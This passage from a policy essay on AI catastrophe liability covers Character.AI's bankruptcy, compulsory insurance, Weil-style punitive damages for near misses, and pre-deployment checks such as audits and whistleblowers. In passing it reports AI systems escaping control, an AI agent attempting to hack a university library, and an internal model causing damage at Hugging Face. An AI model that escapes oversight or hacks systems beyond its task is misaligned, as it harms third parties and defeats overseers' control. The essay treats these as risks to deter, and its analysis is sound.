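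The company may also take up an activity that is too dangerous for society, because other people bear most of the risk. Many managers would spend more than these sums imply, because they do not want to hurt anyone and a catastrophe could kill them too. But a law that relies on these motives gives the public little protection from reckless or overconfident managers.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

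Character.AI's bankruptcy is a small-scale example of how little victims may be able to collect. The chatbot company filed on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In January, the company and Google had agreed in principle to settle five lawsuits by families. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that the settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI filed.

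The company announced two sales on December 2, and a judge still has to approve both. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid for the company's platform at over $32 million and Disney's bid for a technology license and certain other assets at $20 million. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, about five months of the company's recent losses. The families may have to share that cash with other creditors, although they may still be able to collect from Google.

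The lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The lawsuits also lowered its value. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) reports that Character.AI's banker approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but saw the legal troubles as a serious obstacle. States can still seek orders to stop dangerous conduct by a bankrupt company. Disney wants the court to protect it from claims over Character.AI's past, though that protection would not cover harm that Disney's own products cause later.

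In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology, bought out its earlier investors and brought its founders to Google. When victims win in court, it is much harder for them to recover money that has already left the company.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

If a developer had to insure itself against the full $10 trillion, the premium would make it take account of harm it could never pay for. If the 1% risk were for a single year, a fair premium would be $100 billion. That is more than Anthropic's annual revenue, which is less than $70 billion at its third-quarter rate. A developer that could not afford the premium would have to stop or become safer.

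No insurer could sell such a policy. Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. CSIS reports that OpenAI's coverage is limited to roughly $300 million, or 0.003% of $10 trillion. Insurers are also withdrawing from ordinary AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports.

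Smaller compulsory policies would still help pay victims, but they could make developers less careful. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is and adjust the premium to match. Otherwise the customer pays the same premium however careful it is, and no longer risks its own money. Shavell's later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), adds that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets whose work would be worth the risk.

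According to CSIS, insurers can't currently see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. Independent audits could supply that information, and premiums would then give developers a reason to act on the auditor's findings. CSIS therefore recommends licensed verifiers.

It also suggests a federal backstop modeled on the 1957 Price-Anderson Act. Under that law, nuclear plants buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all reactor owners contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. A shared fund would give AI developers an incentive to watch one another, but a liability cap would weaken that incentive because taxpayers or victims would bear any losses above it.

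### Penalties for near misses

Another reply is to make companies pay for the risks they take without waiting for a disaster. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages in cases of smaller AI harms that could easily have been much worse. A developer can pay these damages even if it could never cover the harm from a catastrophe.

Suppose one in every 1,000 model escapes would cause the $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from each escape is then $10 billion. A company with ten escapes a year would face the same 1% yearly risk as before. If the penalty were $10 billion per escape, the company would pay $100 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. The spending on prevention would then be worthwhile for the company as well as for society.

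Nobody knows what fraction of escapes lead to a disaster. If one in a million escapes did, the right penalty would be $10 million. California's $1 million maximum would be right only if one in ten million did. A regulator could start with modest penalties and raise them for incidents that got past more safeguards.

Large penalties would also discourage companies from reporting near misses. If a reported incident costs R, a hidden one costs H when exposed, and q is the chance of exposure, hiding pays when

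R > q × H.

To deter a company from hiding an incident when the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty for hiding it must be at least ten times the penalty for reporting it. If audits and whistleblowers raised that chance to 50%, twice would be enough. Better detection would therefore let regulators treat honest companies more leniently without encouraging others to hide their incidents.

### Which checks can act in time?

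Some harms are irreversible, so the most useful checks are those that can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

| Check | Earliest it can act | What it needs to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Before a model's first internal use, if auditors are already in place | Someone with the power to stop the model |
| Whistleblower reports | As soon as staff notice the danger | An official who can respond within days |
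| Short selling | Once investors can obtain evidence | A listed company and a danger that threatens its profits |
| Lawsuits | Usually after an injury or a near miss | A judge willing to order changes quickly |
| Competition | Before a customer buys | Customers who can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves |

Of these checks, audits and whistleblower reports are the most likely to catch a danger early. A yearly audit would often come too late, but an evaluator who works inside the company could see a failed test the same day, and an engineer might see the danger even sooner. A whistleblower reward that depends on a penalty would be paid years later, but the hope of receiving it might prompt an early report. Neither the evaluator nor the engineer can stop the model on their own, and none of the three state AI laws gives an auditor that power.

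Courts can sometimes act before a disaster. The nonprofits argue in their complaint that a judge should halt new models now, citing near misses such as an AI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. A court order avoids Shavell's problem because it works even if the company could never pay for the harm. But judges seldom have the technical staff to decide quickly which model is too dangerous.

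Short sellers and competitors can test models that are already public, which may prevent a later disaster but can't stop one that begins inside the company.

Direct safety rules would not depend on the company's wealth either. Shavell points out that their quality depends on what the regulator knows, and that a company can obey them and still take on too much risky work. Rules that apply only at release would not have covered the internal model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. A regulator would need to set conditions for internal use, such as isolation from the internet during hacking tests.

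These checks may not have much time to work. Anthropic warned in its filing that AI-built models could arrive so quickly that it might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In that case, evaluators would have to be inside the company before training finished, and someone would need the authority to make the company wait for their results.
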